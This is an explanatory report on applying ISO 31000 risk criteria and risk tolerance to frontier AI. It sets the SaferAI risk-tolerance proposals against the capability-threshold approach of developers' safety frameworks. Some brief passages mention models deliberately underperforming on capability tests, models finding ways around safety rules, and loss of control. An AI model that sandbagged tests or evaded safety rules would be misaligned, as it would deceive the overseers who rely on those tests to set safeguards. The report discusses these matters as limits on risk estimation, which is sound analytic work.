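# Adapting ISO 31000 risk criteria and risk tolerance to frontier AI risk management

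## What ISO 31000 asks for and how capability thresholds work

ISO 31000 is an international guideline on managing risk for organisations of every kind and size. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, issued the current edition in February 2018. The guideline sets out how an organisation decides what risk it will take, finds and studies the risks it faces, and deals with those it will not accept.

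Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer biology questions and carry out long tasks. The companies that develop these models mostly manage severe risks by a different method from ISO 31000's. Each publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities a future model might have and commits the company to particular safeguards once a model has them. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold.

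Some researchers want developers to add parts of the ISO method to these policies: a stated maximum level of risk, a named person accountable for each risk, and a procedure for reducing risk until what remains is acceptable. Others think capability thresholds already serve this purpose, or that ISO 31000 is poorly suited to a technology with so many uses.

### The ISO 31000 process

ISO 31000 (*Risk management*, 2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so risk includes opportunities as well as accidents. Safety standards use a narrower meaning. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a comparison of ISO standards with developers' policies, cites the medical device standard, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Most writing on AI risk uses the narrower meaning.

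An organisation starts the process by defining the scope, context and criteria. The scope sets out which activities and decisions the process covers, over what period and with what exclusions. The context is everything that affects the activity, including external factors such as law, politics, technology and other people's expectations, and internal ones such as the organisation's culture, staff and money.

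The organisation next sets its risk criteria, before it assesses any particular risk. It should specify how much risk, and of what type, it may or may not take in pursuit of its objectives, and how it will judge whether a risk is significant. The matters ISO lists for this step include how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, how to derive a level of risk from them, and how to account for several risks that occur together or in sequence. The criteria should reflect the organisation's values, objectives and resources, and take into consideration its obligations and the views of stakeholders. ISO describes the criteria as dynamic and advises organisations to keep reviewing them and amend them if necessary.

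The organisation then identifies its risks, including those whose sources it does not control. It looks for causes, events and consequences, and should allow for the limits of its knowledge and the biases of the people involved.

Risk analysis is the study of how likely each event is, how large its consequences would be, and how well existing controls work. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk. The analysis can use words, numbers or both. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and that a combination of techniques generally gives more insight in such cases. Much of the later argument about AI concerns events of this kind.

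In risk evaluation, the organisation compares the results of its risk analysis with its risk criteria. It may then decide to do nothing further, maintain its existing controls, analyse the risk more closely, consider how to treat it, or reconsider its objectives. But AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of what a model can do. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues point out that such a test belongs to risk analysis in ISO's scheme.

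Treatment is the step at which the organisation changes the risk. ISO gives seven options, which an organisation can combine:

- avoiding the risk by not starting, or not continuing, the activity that gives rise to it, as when a developer cancels a training run;
- taking or increasing the risk in order to pursue an opportunity, as when a developer offers a model to more customers;
- removing the source of the risk, for example by filtering texts on dangerous pathogens out of the training data;
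- changing the likelihood, for example by training the model to refuse harmful requests;
- changing the consequences, for example by paying for faster detection of disease outbreaks;
- sharing the risk, through contracts or insurance;
- retaining the risk by informed decision.

To treat a risk, the organisation chooses a measure, carries it out, checks how well it worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation treats the risk again. A written plan should record why the organisation chose the measure, who is accountable for approving it and who for carrying it out, what resources it needs, how to measure its performance and when it should be complete.

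If no treatment is available, or none changes the risk enough, ISO 31000 advises the organisation to record the risk and keep it under review. Its listed treatment options include avoiding the risk by stopping the activity, but the guideline does not require the organisation to do so.

Monitoring, review and consultation with the people affected by the risk continue through every stage. The organisation also documents and reports on the process, partly to help top management and any oversight bodies meet their responsibilities. Top management is accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies are accountable for overseeing risk management. Both should make sure that the organisation names risk owners, the individuals with the accountability and authority to manage risk.

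ISO 31000 does not prescribe a level of acceptable risk, because it is meant for any organisation and any type of risk, and a single level could hardly suit them all. A company could therefore follow every step carefully and still retain a very large risk, provided that the decision was informed and met criteria the company had set for itself. ISO offers the document as guidance and rules out its use for certification.

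A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894:2023, applies the ISO 31000 process to AI and adds advice, such as reviewing public information about comparable systems on the market. It mainly addresses narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which surveys unsolved problems at each stage of the process.

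ISO is also revising ISO 31000. The project for a third edition began on 11 October 2024, according to *Risk management*, the entry for it from the German standards body DIN. A working group of ISO's risk management committee is drafting the new edition, and ISO gives its committee on artificial intelligence access to the risk committee's documents. National bodies began studying and voting on a committee draft of the new edition of ISO's *Risk management* on 7 January 2026, and the comment period closed on 1 March. In June 2026 ISO still listed the draft at that stage, with the same public scope summary as the 2018 edition. The 2018 text therefore remains the point of reference.

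### What ISO means by tolerance

ISO 31000 defines eight terms, but not "risk appetite" or "risk tolerance". A separate vocabulary, ISO 31073 (ISO's *Risk Management*, 2022), defines both, having taken them from a 2009 guide. The table gives the five definitions that matter most here, each illustrated with an AI model that could help someone plan an attack.

| Term | Definition in ISO 31073:2022 | Illustration |
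|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | "terms of reference against which the significance of risk is evaluated" | A rule that no release may raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than a set amount |
| Risk owner | "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk" | An executive who answers for misuse of the model and can delay its release |
| Residual risk | "risk remaining after risk treatment" | The chance of an attack with refusals, monitoring and security in place |
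| Risk appetite | "amount and type of risk that an organization is willing to pursue or retain" | How much danger of misuse the company will take on for the sake of a wide release |
| Risk tolerance | An organisation's or interested party's "readiness to bear the residual risk" in order to achieve its objectives | The willingness of the company, or of the public, to live with the danger that remains |

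In ISO's vocabulary, risk tolerance means readiness to bear the risk that remains after treatment. The definition sets no numerical limit and no consequence for exceeding one. Proposals for frontier AI use the term more strictly, to mean a maximum level of risk that the developer must not exceed, stated in advance as a likelihood and severity of harm. Some authors call this a risk threshold. Aviation authorities set this kind of limit when they cap the rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour.

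A reader who assumes that "risk tolerance" in an AI proposal is used in ISO's sense will therefore misread it. The closest ISO concept to a hard ceiling is the part of the risk criteria that states how much risk the organisation may or may not take. Even that is a loose match, because an organisation may amend its criteria and may express them in words rather than numbers. In the rest of this discussion, "risk tolerance" means a hard ceiling on risk.

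Under ISO's definition, risk tolerance can belong to the organisation or to an "interested party", meaning anyone a decision can affect. This matters for the AI debate because a developer and the people its models affect may have different tolerances for the same residual risk.

### The if-then logic of a capability threshold

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* defines a threshold as a preset point above which further mitigation becomes necessary. A frontier safety framework sets that point in terms of a model's capabilities. The developer commits that if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and it will delay the model if they are not.

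The clearest worked example is in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023. It concerns the risk that a model could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, greatly increasing the number of people able to make them.

The developer first describes the dangerous ability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. Here, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

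Next the developer needs a test. Ideally, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise would try to make and release such a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers approximate it. They might have volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless substitute, which is informative but slow and expensive. They might put volunteers in touch with a human expert acting as a future model, learn where expert help matters most, and build quick automated tests from the transcripts. When Karnofsky wrote, the most common tests were simpler, such as sets of questions on chemistry and biology.

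The simple tests give stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. Answering questions about biology is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser. A model that does well may still be a poor adviser, because it might have memorised similar questions from its training data. A poor result can also mislead if the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, since a different prompt, further training or software tools can raise performance. To address the first problem, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, where the developer puts safeguards into effect when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present. To address the second, he wants experienced researchers to have the time and resources to get the best performance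 they can from the model.

The example then requires two safeguards. First, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. Second, it may store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. The second safeguard supports the first because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. To test the first safeguard, a "red team" attacks the model, and the developer counts the protection as sufficient only if the red team fails.

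A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not deploy or even store the model. In practice, this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear. If a model lacks the dangerous ability, it needs none of these measures, and its developer can proceed under the commitment.

Company policies differ in names, number of levels and detail, but early ones shared this structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found the same commitments across the frameworks it examined. Developers would assess whether their models were approaching thresholds, protect model weights and restrict deployment when they were, and halt development and deployment if mitigations proved insufficient.

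Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues match much of this to ISO 31000 step by step, using the frameworks of five large developers. The capability threshold serves as the risk criteria, model tests supply most of the analysis, comparing test results with the threshold is the evaluation, and the safeguards are the treatment. The two fit least well on risk identification. ISO advises a broad search for risks, whereas most frameworks start from a short fixed list, typically weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The frameworks also have useful features that general standards lack, such as early indicators that trigger deeper testing and safeguards designed for language models.

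### The Seoul commitments

Governments introduced the language of risk tolerance to frontier AI risk management in May 2024, when the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's press release of 21 May, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai among them. The UK government had added further signatories by February 2025.

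Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It may develop and deploy a model further only if it assesses that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve that, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. It must also assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for the work.

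Like ISO 31000, the Seoul commitments cover residual risk, assigned responsibility and treatment until the risk falls below a limit. They are stricter about risks that no treatment can sufficiently change. ISO 31000 advises recording and monitoring such risks, while the signatories promised not to develop or deploy the model.

A note at the end of the text lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, deployment context or other relevant factors, so long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. A company can therefore meet a commitment about intolerable risk with a threshold that describes only what a model can do. Both sides of the later debate can cite the Seoul text, one for its wording about residual risk and the other for this note.

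### From ability to risk

An ability is one ingredient of risk. To get from the weapons tripwire to an actual level of danger, somebody would have to combine it with several other quantities. In a much simplified form:

extra successful attacks per year = serious attempts per year × share of attempts that get past the safeguards × increase in the chance of success due to the model

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten people a year make a serious attempt, the safeguards fail against one in a hundred, and the model's advice raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. The result is 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 extra attacks a year, or one in a hundred years. With a thousand attempts a year, the result is one extra attack every year, although the model has the same ability and safeguards and is on the same side of the threshold. To complete the estimate, we would multiply by the harm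 per attack, for which the tripwire also gives only a minimum, "catastrophically damaging".

Critics of capability thresholds object to this gap. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found that thresholds are "only implicitly connected to risk", often with no explicit mapping to likelihoods or consequences. They add that it is unclear whether levels for different dangers are comparable. A developer's top level for cyberattacks might represent far more or far less risk than its top level for biological weapons. In the 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues describe capability as a proxy for risk that captures mainly the possibility of harm and often neglects outside factors such as who is likely to attack. They argue that without a link to concrete harm, a developer finds it harder to justify its safeguards or judge how strong they should be.

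The criticism accurately describes what the documents contain, but setting thresholds still involves judgements of risk. Karnofsky's example relies on several, including a "substantial chance" of success, a "catastrophically damaging" weapon and a theft that is "highly unlikely". He also writes that the wisdom of any such commitment depends on how much risk the weapons in question pose. Whoever drafts a tripwire and picks the safeguards has accepted some amount of remaining danger, if only by implication. ISO 31000 would not by itself require the developer to give a number, since an organisation can express likelihood and consequences in words. But the developer would have to decide openly, and beforehand, how to define and measure them and how much of the resulting risk it may take.

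The parties disagree about whether an outsider, or the developer itself, can tell from a capability threshold how much risk the developer is accepting. They also disagree about whether a threshold that doesn't show this needs fixing, or whether the developer is sensible not to guess.

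## The case for setting a risk tolerance first

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, wants developers to state how much risk they accept before anything else. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that a developer first commit to a maximum level of risk, then work out which capability thresholds and safeguards keep risk below that level.

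The framework has four parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. This resembles the ISO 31000 process, though Campos and colleagues started instead from a comparison of risk management standards, practice in aviation and nuclear power, and the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Their risk tolerance is stricter than ISO's risk criteria because a developer that cannot stay below it has to stop.

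### The risk a developer accepts without stating it

Campos and colleagues argue that a developer sets a risk tolerance whenever it ties specific safeguards to a specific level of capability, but that most outsiders cannot tell what that tolerance is. In February 2025 they wrote that no AI developer had set one explicitly.

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, an undated SaferAI post about an earlier version of the framework, illustrates this with a conversation that SaferAI says it often encountered. Two people discuss the safeguards that Anthropic requires at AI Safety Level 3, one of the company's levels of dangerous capability. The first thinks the safeguards are too weak because a particular scenario could kill more than a million people and seems quite likely. The second puts the scenario's probability at about 5% and, when asked, calls that acceptable because the risk could not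 go much lower and inaction would be at least as dangerous.

The two people disagree about how likely the disaster is, and may also disagree about how much danger is tolerable. Better tests of the model could narrow the disagreement about likelihood, but they could not settle whether a 5% chance of a million deaths is acceptable. If a policy contains only a capability threshold and a list of safeguards, a critic has no estimate or limit to dispute. The post quotes Anthropic's aim of bringing risks to society "below acceptable levels", from a report on its model Claude 3 Opus, but the quoted statement does not give the level.

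According to the post, some developers probably already make numerical estimates but keep them private because numbers seem unserious. In its account, these estimates probably rely on a few experts and a few scenarios, and are too low because the companies are racing one another. The post gives no evidence for this suspicion, and outsiders could hardly confirm or refute it without published estimates.

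Campos and colleagues also worry that risk will creep upward. As models become more capable, adequate safeguards become harder to build. A developer with no fixed limit can accept slightly more remaining risk with each release without ever breaking its own policy. A developer with a stated tolerance could still raise the figure, but if the figure were public, people would see it change.

The post also argues that a regulator that sets capability thresholds has to keep revising them and the matching safeguards as the technology changes, while a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe can stay the same. Such a limit can also be compared with those that regulators in other industries already use.

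The post acknowledges that early estimates may be poor, but argues that in nuclear power even weak estimates led experts to publish their methods, invite criticism and improve their work with regulators. Critics doubt that AI risk can follow the same path. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a later SaferAI paper that scores developers' policies, gives a reason for urgency: some harms from AI could be irreversible or very large, which leaves little room to learn from mistakes.

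### Two ways to state a tolerance

Campos and colleagues prefer to express risk tolerance as a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as less than a 1% chance of causing $500 million in economic damage in a year. Their model is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

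For harms whose severity is hard to measure, the developer can instead describe a scenario in words and cap its probability. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% annual limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They see this as a short-term solution while measurement methods improve. However, whether the cap is acceptable depends heavily on how the scenario is described. A 10% annual chance might be tolerable if "damage" means a brief local power cut, but reckless if it means the loss of a national grid.

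The numerical form is also ambiguous. Campos and colleagues describe it as probability multiplied by severity, but their examples cap the chance of a loss of a given size, which is a different rule. A 1% annual chance of losing $500 million and a 0.01% annual chance of losing $50 billion both have an expected loss of $5 million a year, so a limit on the product would allow both or neither. A developer that cares more about the larger disaster would need a separate cap on its probability.

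Campos and colleagues think that regulators should, in principle, set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, they want developers to set and document their own tolerance, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

Nobody can directly measure a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster, so the framework translates the tolerance into things a developer can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator (KCI) shows how well safeguards work, such as the share of misuse attempts they block. The developer sets thresholds for both, and if the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must reach the corresponding one.

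Model capability is the most important key risk indicator (KRI), and its threshold is the familiar capability threshold. Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch for signs outside the company, such as criminals using language models more or new software tools that make existing models more effective. A model can therefore become riskier, and need stronger safeguards, without changing.

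The framework has KCIs for three kinds of safeguard:

- containment, which controls access to the model, including protection of its weights from theft;
- deployment measures, such as filters on requests and answers, which a developer might assess by how often users get round them;
- assurance processes, which would provide positive evidence that a model able to cause serious harm will not do so.

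Assurance processes matter once a model is so capable that its developer can no longer argue that it is incapable of harm. Campos and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave a high guarantee of safety for large language models. They ask developers to have credible plans for creating such processes and to state the assumptions behind those plans.

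A risk model connects the indicators with the tolerance. It describes, step by step, how an AI model could lead to harm, and gives a probability or size for each step. Where data are lacking, experts estimate these values in a structured survey. For example, they might judge which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Unlike most test scores, scores on a test made up of such tasks would correspond to a level of real-world risk.

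Given a risk model, any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. A developer that knows its tolerance can use the model's capability to calculate how good its safeguards must be, or use the quality of its safeguards to calculate how capable a model it may build. Campos and colleagues think developers will often have to do the second calculation, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can vary. If the capability and the safeguards are both known, anyone with the risk model can calculate the tolerance the developer has in effect adopted.

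If safeguards cannot reach the required KCI threshold, the developer must pause development until they can. The Seoul signatories made a similar promise, but the framework makes it easier to tell when the promise applies, because the developer must calculate the threshold in advance.

Campos and colleagues illustrate the pairing with a fictional rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The paper's wording is damages "below $500M", apparently a slip.) The security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND that grades how hard a model's weights are to steal.

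The rule is incomplete even as an illustration, because protection against theft does not stop a criminal from using the model through an ordinary account. A model sold to the public would also need a deployment threshold. Campos and colleagues note that it is still difficult to establish such a numerical link between capability and risk with current methods.

### A worked example

A smaller example with invented figures shows how the calculation works. Ten criminal groups each attempt one major cyberattack a year, and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success without AI. A new model would raise this chance to 2% for any group that could use it freely. The developer will tolerate 0.03 additional successful attacks a year, or about one every 33 years.

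Let b be the share of misuse that the safeguards block. A group that the safeguards block gets no help from the model and falls back to its original 0.5% chance. Then:

added successes per year = 10 × (0.02 − 0.005) × (1 − b) = 0.15 × (1 − b)

Without safeguards, the model adds 0.15 successes a year, five times the tolerance of 0.03. To meet the tolerance, the developer can let through at most a fifth of the misuse, so b must be at least 80%.

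If a stronger model raises the chance of success to 5%, the added successes become 10 × 0.045 × (1 − b), and b must be about 93%. The share of misuse that gets through must fall from 20% to less than 7%.

In the framework's terms, the test score that experts associate with a 2% chance of success is a KRI threshold, and blocking 80% of misuse is the corresponding KCI threshold. A higher score, associated with a 5% chance, requires blocking 93%. The same formula can also be solved for its other variables.

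| What the developer fixes | What follows |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.03; model raises success to 2% | Safeguards must block at least 80% |
| Tolerance of 0.03; model raises success to 5% | Safeguards must block about 93% |
| Tolerance of 0.03; safeguards block 90% | Model may raise success to 3.5% at most |
| Model raises success to 5%; safeguards block 80% | Implied tolerance of 0.09 added successes a year |

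The last row of the table shows the upward creep in risk that worries Campos and colleagues. A developer that kept its old safeguards for the stronger model would triple the added risk, but someone who saw only the safeguards would notice no decline because they would block the same share of misuse as before. The halt rule applies in the third row if the best available safeguards block 90% of misuse. The developer must then put the stronger model on hold, though it could go ahead with a model that raised success to 3.5%.

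These results depend on the risk model as much as on the tolerance. With twenty groups instead of ten, the first model would need safeguards that block 90%. The formula also assumes that nobody steals the weights, since safeguards would block nothing (b = 0) for a group that had them. The developer would therefore need a containment threshold as well as the 80% threshold for safeguards.

### The risk budget and the risk register

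Campos and colleagues compare a numerical tolerance to a budget. A developer divides the total risk it may take among the abilities it wants to develop. A developer that wants to build a strong coding model might allot more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other dangers. Expert advice should guide the division, which should take into account the benefits of each ability and the purpose of the model.

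In the worked example, if the developer had to reserve a third of its 0.03 budget for a different kind of attack, the first model's safeguards would have to block about 87% of misuse instead of 80%. The main attraction of a budget is that the developer has to add up risks that might each look acceptable alone. But the framework allows different units for different dangers, such as dollars for cyberattacks and deaths for biological weapons. A developer can't add those up, or move risk from one to the other, without deciding how many dollars of damage are as bad as a death. Campos and colleagues do not say how to decide that.

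The developer tracks all this in a risk register, a central record that it updates continuously and that all employees can use to check the status of each risk. Campos and colleagues suggest six entries for each risk, filled in here for the worked example.

| Entry | Worked example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | The executive who answers for criminal misuse in cyberattacks |
| Risk level, before and after safeguards | 0.15 added successes a year before, 0.03 after |
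| Key risk indicators | Score on a hacking test; reports of criminals using AI |
| State of safeguards and key control indicators | 80% of misuse blocked in the latest test |
| Which KRI levels require which KCI levels | 2% chance of success requires 80% blocked; 5% requires 93% |
| Action plan | Reach 93% before the next model is ready, with named staff, a deadline and a budget |

Much of this would also appear in an ISO 31000 treatment plan, but the row linking levels of danger to required levels of protection is an addition. Campos and colleagues assign each risk a single owner, alongside advisers, auditors and a supervising board.

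In a short forum summary of the framework, SaferAI says the risk management policy should be fairly stable, while the register changes often. A developer could then respond to a new type of attack by updating its estimates and safeguards, without reconsidering how much risk it accepts.

### Work before the final training run

Campos and colleagues argue that developers can limit delays by doing most of this work during planning, before the final training run of a new model begins. At that stage a developer can study known risks, build risk models, set the tolerance and calculate the paired thresholds. It can also use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, to predict which KRI thresholds the new model will cross.

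One argument for setting a risk tolerance early is that some safeguards, especially strong protection for model weights, take a long time to build. Another is that a team that does its risk analysis well before a release faces less commercial pressure to weaken the analysis to meet a deadline.

The early work should cover a wide range of risks. Campos and colleagues would let a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would require the developer to document why. This is a much broader starting point than the short fixed lists in most frontier safety frameworks.

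The developer can't measure the key risk indicators (KRIs) until there is a model to test. It must repeat the tests during training and again after release, because new tools and techniques can make a finished model more capable. The testers should aim for an upper estimate of what the model can do, and try as hard to draw out its abilities as a real attacker would.

The other task is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody included in the risk model. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long texts. A developer might assume that a model could help with biological weapons only through knowledge from its training, then find that a user can supply the missing knowledge in a document. The developer would have to revise the risk model and perhaps the thresholds, so planning ahead makes a late delay less likely but doesn't rule it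 out.

After release, the developer can use evidence closer to actual harm, such as incidents in its records of customer use. If the original estimates were too optimistic, a rise in these incidents could itself trigger stronger safeguards.

### What SaferAI's later work changed

The 2025 framework depends on risk models but does not explain in detail how to build them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, supply a method, which they developed on cyberattacks. They begin by choosing representative scenarios, because combining every type of attacker, target and attack in their example would give 560 possibilities. They then calculate the risk in each scenario as a product:

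expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Experts first help establish each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimate its value if attackers had a model able to solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty. For each quantity, they give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. A computer draws values from these ranges many times and produces a spread of possible results. The developer can then state, for example, that "there is an X% probability of more than $Y in damage a year", and compare this with a tolerance of the same form.

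The method treats a model's effect on the number of attacks separately from its effect on their chance of success. The worked example covered only the second effect, because it held the number of groups at ten. Suppose the first model also leads ten new groups to attack, each with a 2% chance of success, and that a new group gives up if the safeguards block it. The expected number of added successes is then (10 × 0.015 + 10 × 0.02) × (1 − b), or 0.35 × (1 − b), and the safeguards must block about 91% rather than 80%.

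Murray and colleagues also outline how to apply a general tolerance to particular scenarios. The developer works out how each scenario relates to the broader class of risks it represents, and translates the general tolerance into a limit for that scenario. It then calculates the safeguards needed to stay below this limit and measures whether its actual safeguards are good enough. Murray and colleagues describe these steps in one sentence, without a worked example, although the translation largely determines how strict each scenario's limit is.

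*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. It finds that none of these fields relies on probability limits alone, and that all of them require certain guarantees regardless of probability. An airliner, for instance, must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rare that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probability estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them.

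Touzet and colleagues conclude that some AI risks would cause harm so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove safety against them. This departs from the original framework, in which every risk could in principle have a tolerable probability. They acknowledge that developers cannot currently prove this. Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail, models sometimes find ways around safety rules, and no one can directly test a catastrophic loss of control. Combined with the halt rule, requiring proof would seem to forbid any model that might pose these risks. Touzet and colleagues instead call for urgent research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

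They also suggest one possible arrangement with a clearer division of labour, in which developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a tolerance set beforehand on society's behalf. They consider ISO 31000 less relevant to this kind of modelling than safety standards, because it is more concerned with risks to an organisation than with safety, whereas AI risk extends to society.

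Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) adopt part of this approach in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They use expected harm to derive common thresholds for cyber and biological misuse, so that outsiders can compare companies' requirements. For the automation of AI research, however, they base the threshold on the observed rate of AI progress. Starting from harm seems easiest when both the attacker and the damage can be identified.

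### The limits SaferAI admits

The calculation that connects the parts of Campos and colleagues' framework is its least developed part. They acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand in detail how frontier AI would cause harm, which they need to know to choose sensible thresholds. They also acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that meeting a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance.

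SaferAI also simplified the thresholds by leaving out the conditions of deployment. A model with many users, or with many copies running at once, can pose more risk than the same model in limited use. In its forum summary, SaferAI accepts that thresholds should combine capability with these conditions. It left them out so that developers could move more easily from their existing policies to the new framework.

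The later method is meant to cover fewer kinds of risk than the framework it serves. Murray and colleagues believe that it can extend from cyberattacks to biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but they make no such claim for bias or effects on jobs. Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers have proposed thresholds for harms such as discrimination and deception, while others think such harms are very difficult to express in risk management terms. A developer that followed SaferAI's approach might therefore have precise limits for some risks and none for others.

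Murray and colleagues also list reasons why their estimates could be too low. The method probably understates total risk where rare events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such events separately. It also treats some quantities as independent when they may well rise together, such as the chance of success and the number of attackers it attracts. If a model deliberately does badly on tests, or testers fail to draw out its full ability, every estimate based on those tests will be too low.

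The companion report that applies the method to cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), warns readers not to base decisions directly on its figures without further validation. It relies partly on language models in place of human experts, an approach it describes as experimental. Human experts are scarce, and one risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

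The most awkward limit for the original proposal is that Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as an aggregate level of risk, but the method Murray and colleagues used does not produce a figure for total risk. Murray and colleagues found that experts could give credible estimates only for quite detailed scenarios, so they chose depth over breadth. A developer could therefore show that every scenario it had modelled stayed within its share of the budget and still not know whether its total risk exceeded the tolerance.

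## The case for deciding by capability thresholds

Frontier AI developers set out their shared position in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum accepts that a risk tolerance has the most direct link to effects on society. It favours capability thresholds for now because developers can already test what a model can do, whereas nobody can reliably estimate how much harm will follow.

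### Testing ability instead of estimating harm

The Forum compares types of threshold by how closely they track harm and how easily a developer can measure them. The simplest type is based on the computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to measure, but better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it, and a very large model may be harmless. The Forum would use this type of threshold at most as a first filter. A risk tolerance tracks harm most closely but is the hardest to apply. Capability thresholds fall between the two, and the Forum calls them "an effective compromise".

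A risk tolerance is hard to use partly because data is lacking. Aviation regulators have records of past flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable history, their models may fail in ways nobody has seen, and the effects depend on complicated interactions with society. The Forum adds that choosing the limit involves difficult value judgements, which many parties should discuss. A company that published a tolerance today would be comparing an uncertain estimate of its risk with a limit it had no clear authority to set.

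Testing for a capability requires less information than estimating the chance of an attack. Outside evaluators with access to the model can repeat laboratory trials like those Karnofsky describes and dispute the result. To estimate the chance of an attack, they would also need to know how many people want to carry one out, what materials those people could get, and how often the police would stop them.

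The Forum also values thresholds because they tell developers and regulators in advance what will trigger safeguards. This helps because safeguards against biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks can take a lot of time and money to build. The Forum warns that decisions about safeguards may become ad hoc without a preset threshold.

Developers have largely converged on one threshold for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares the policies of six member companies as of May 2025. A model typically reaches the threshold if it would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with other available resources. Evidence could include the model's ability to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, help someone acquire materials or carry out biological research on its own. The Forum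 advises developers to combine several tests because one result is unlikely to settle the question.

The companies reached this agreement without settling on a probability of attack. However, they have no common definition of "significant" help, and the Forum acknowledges that each developer must use its own judgement, which makes policies harder to compare. They also used different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

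### Rules for a technology that changes within months

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times since September 2023, and its reasons make a practical case for flexible rules. According to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the company stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It instead began to require an argument, based on all the evidence, that a model was far enough from a threshold.

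In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between its tests and the threshold, because the science of testing was not advanced enough to justify a precise figure. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. In 2026 Anthropic abandoned its lists of required controls for future, more capable models because it had found the lists "overly rigid".

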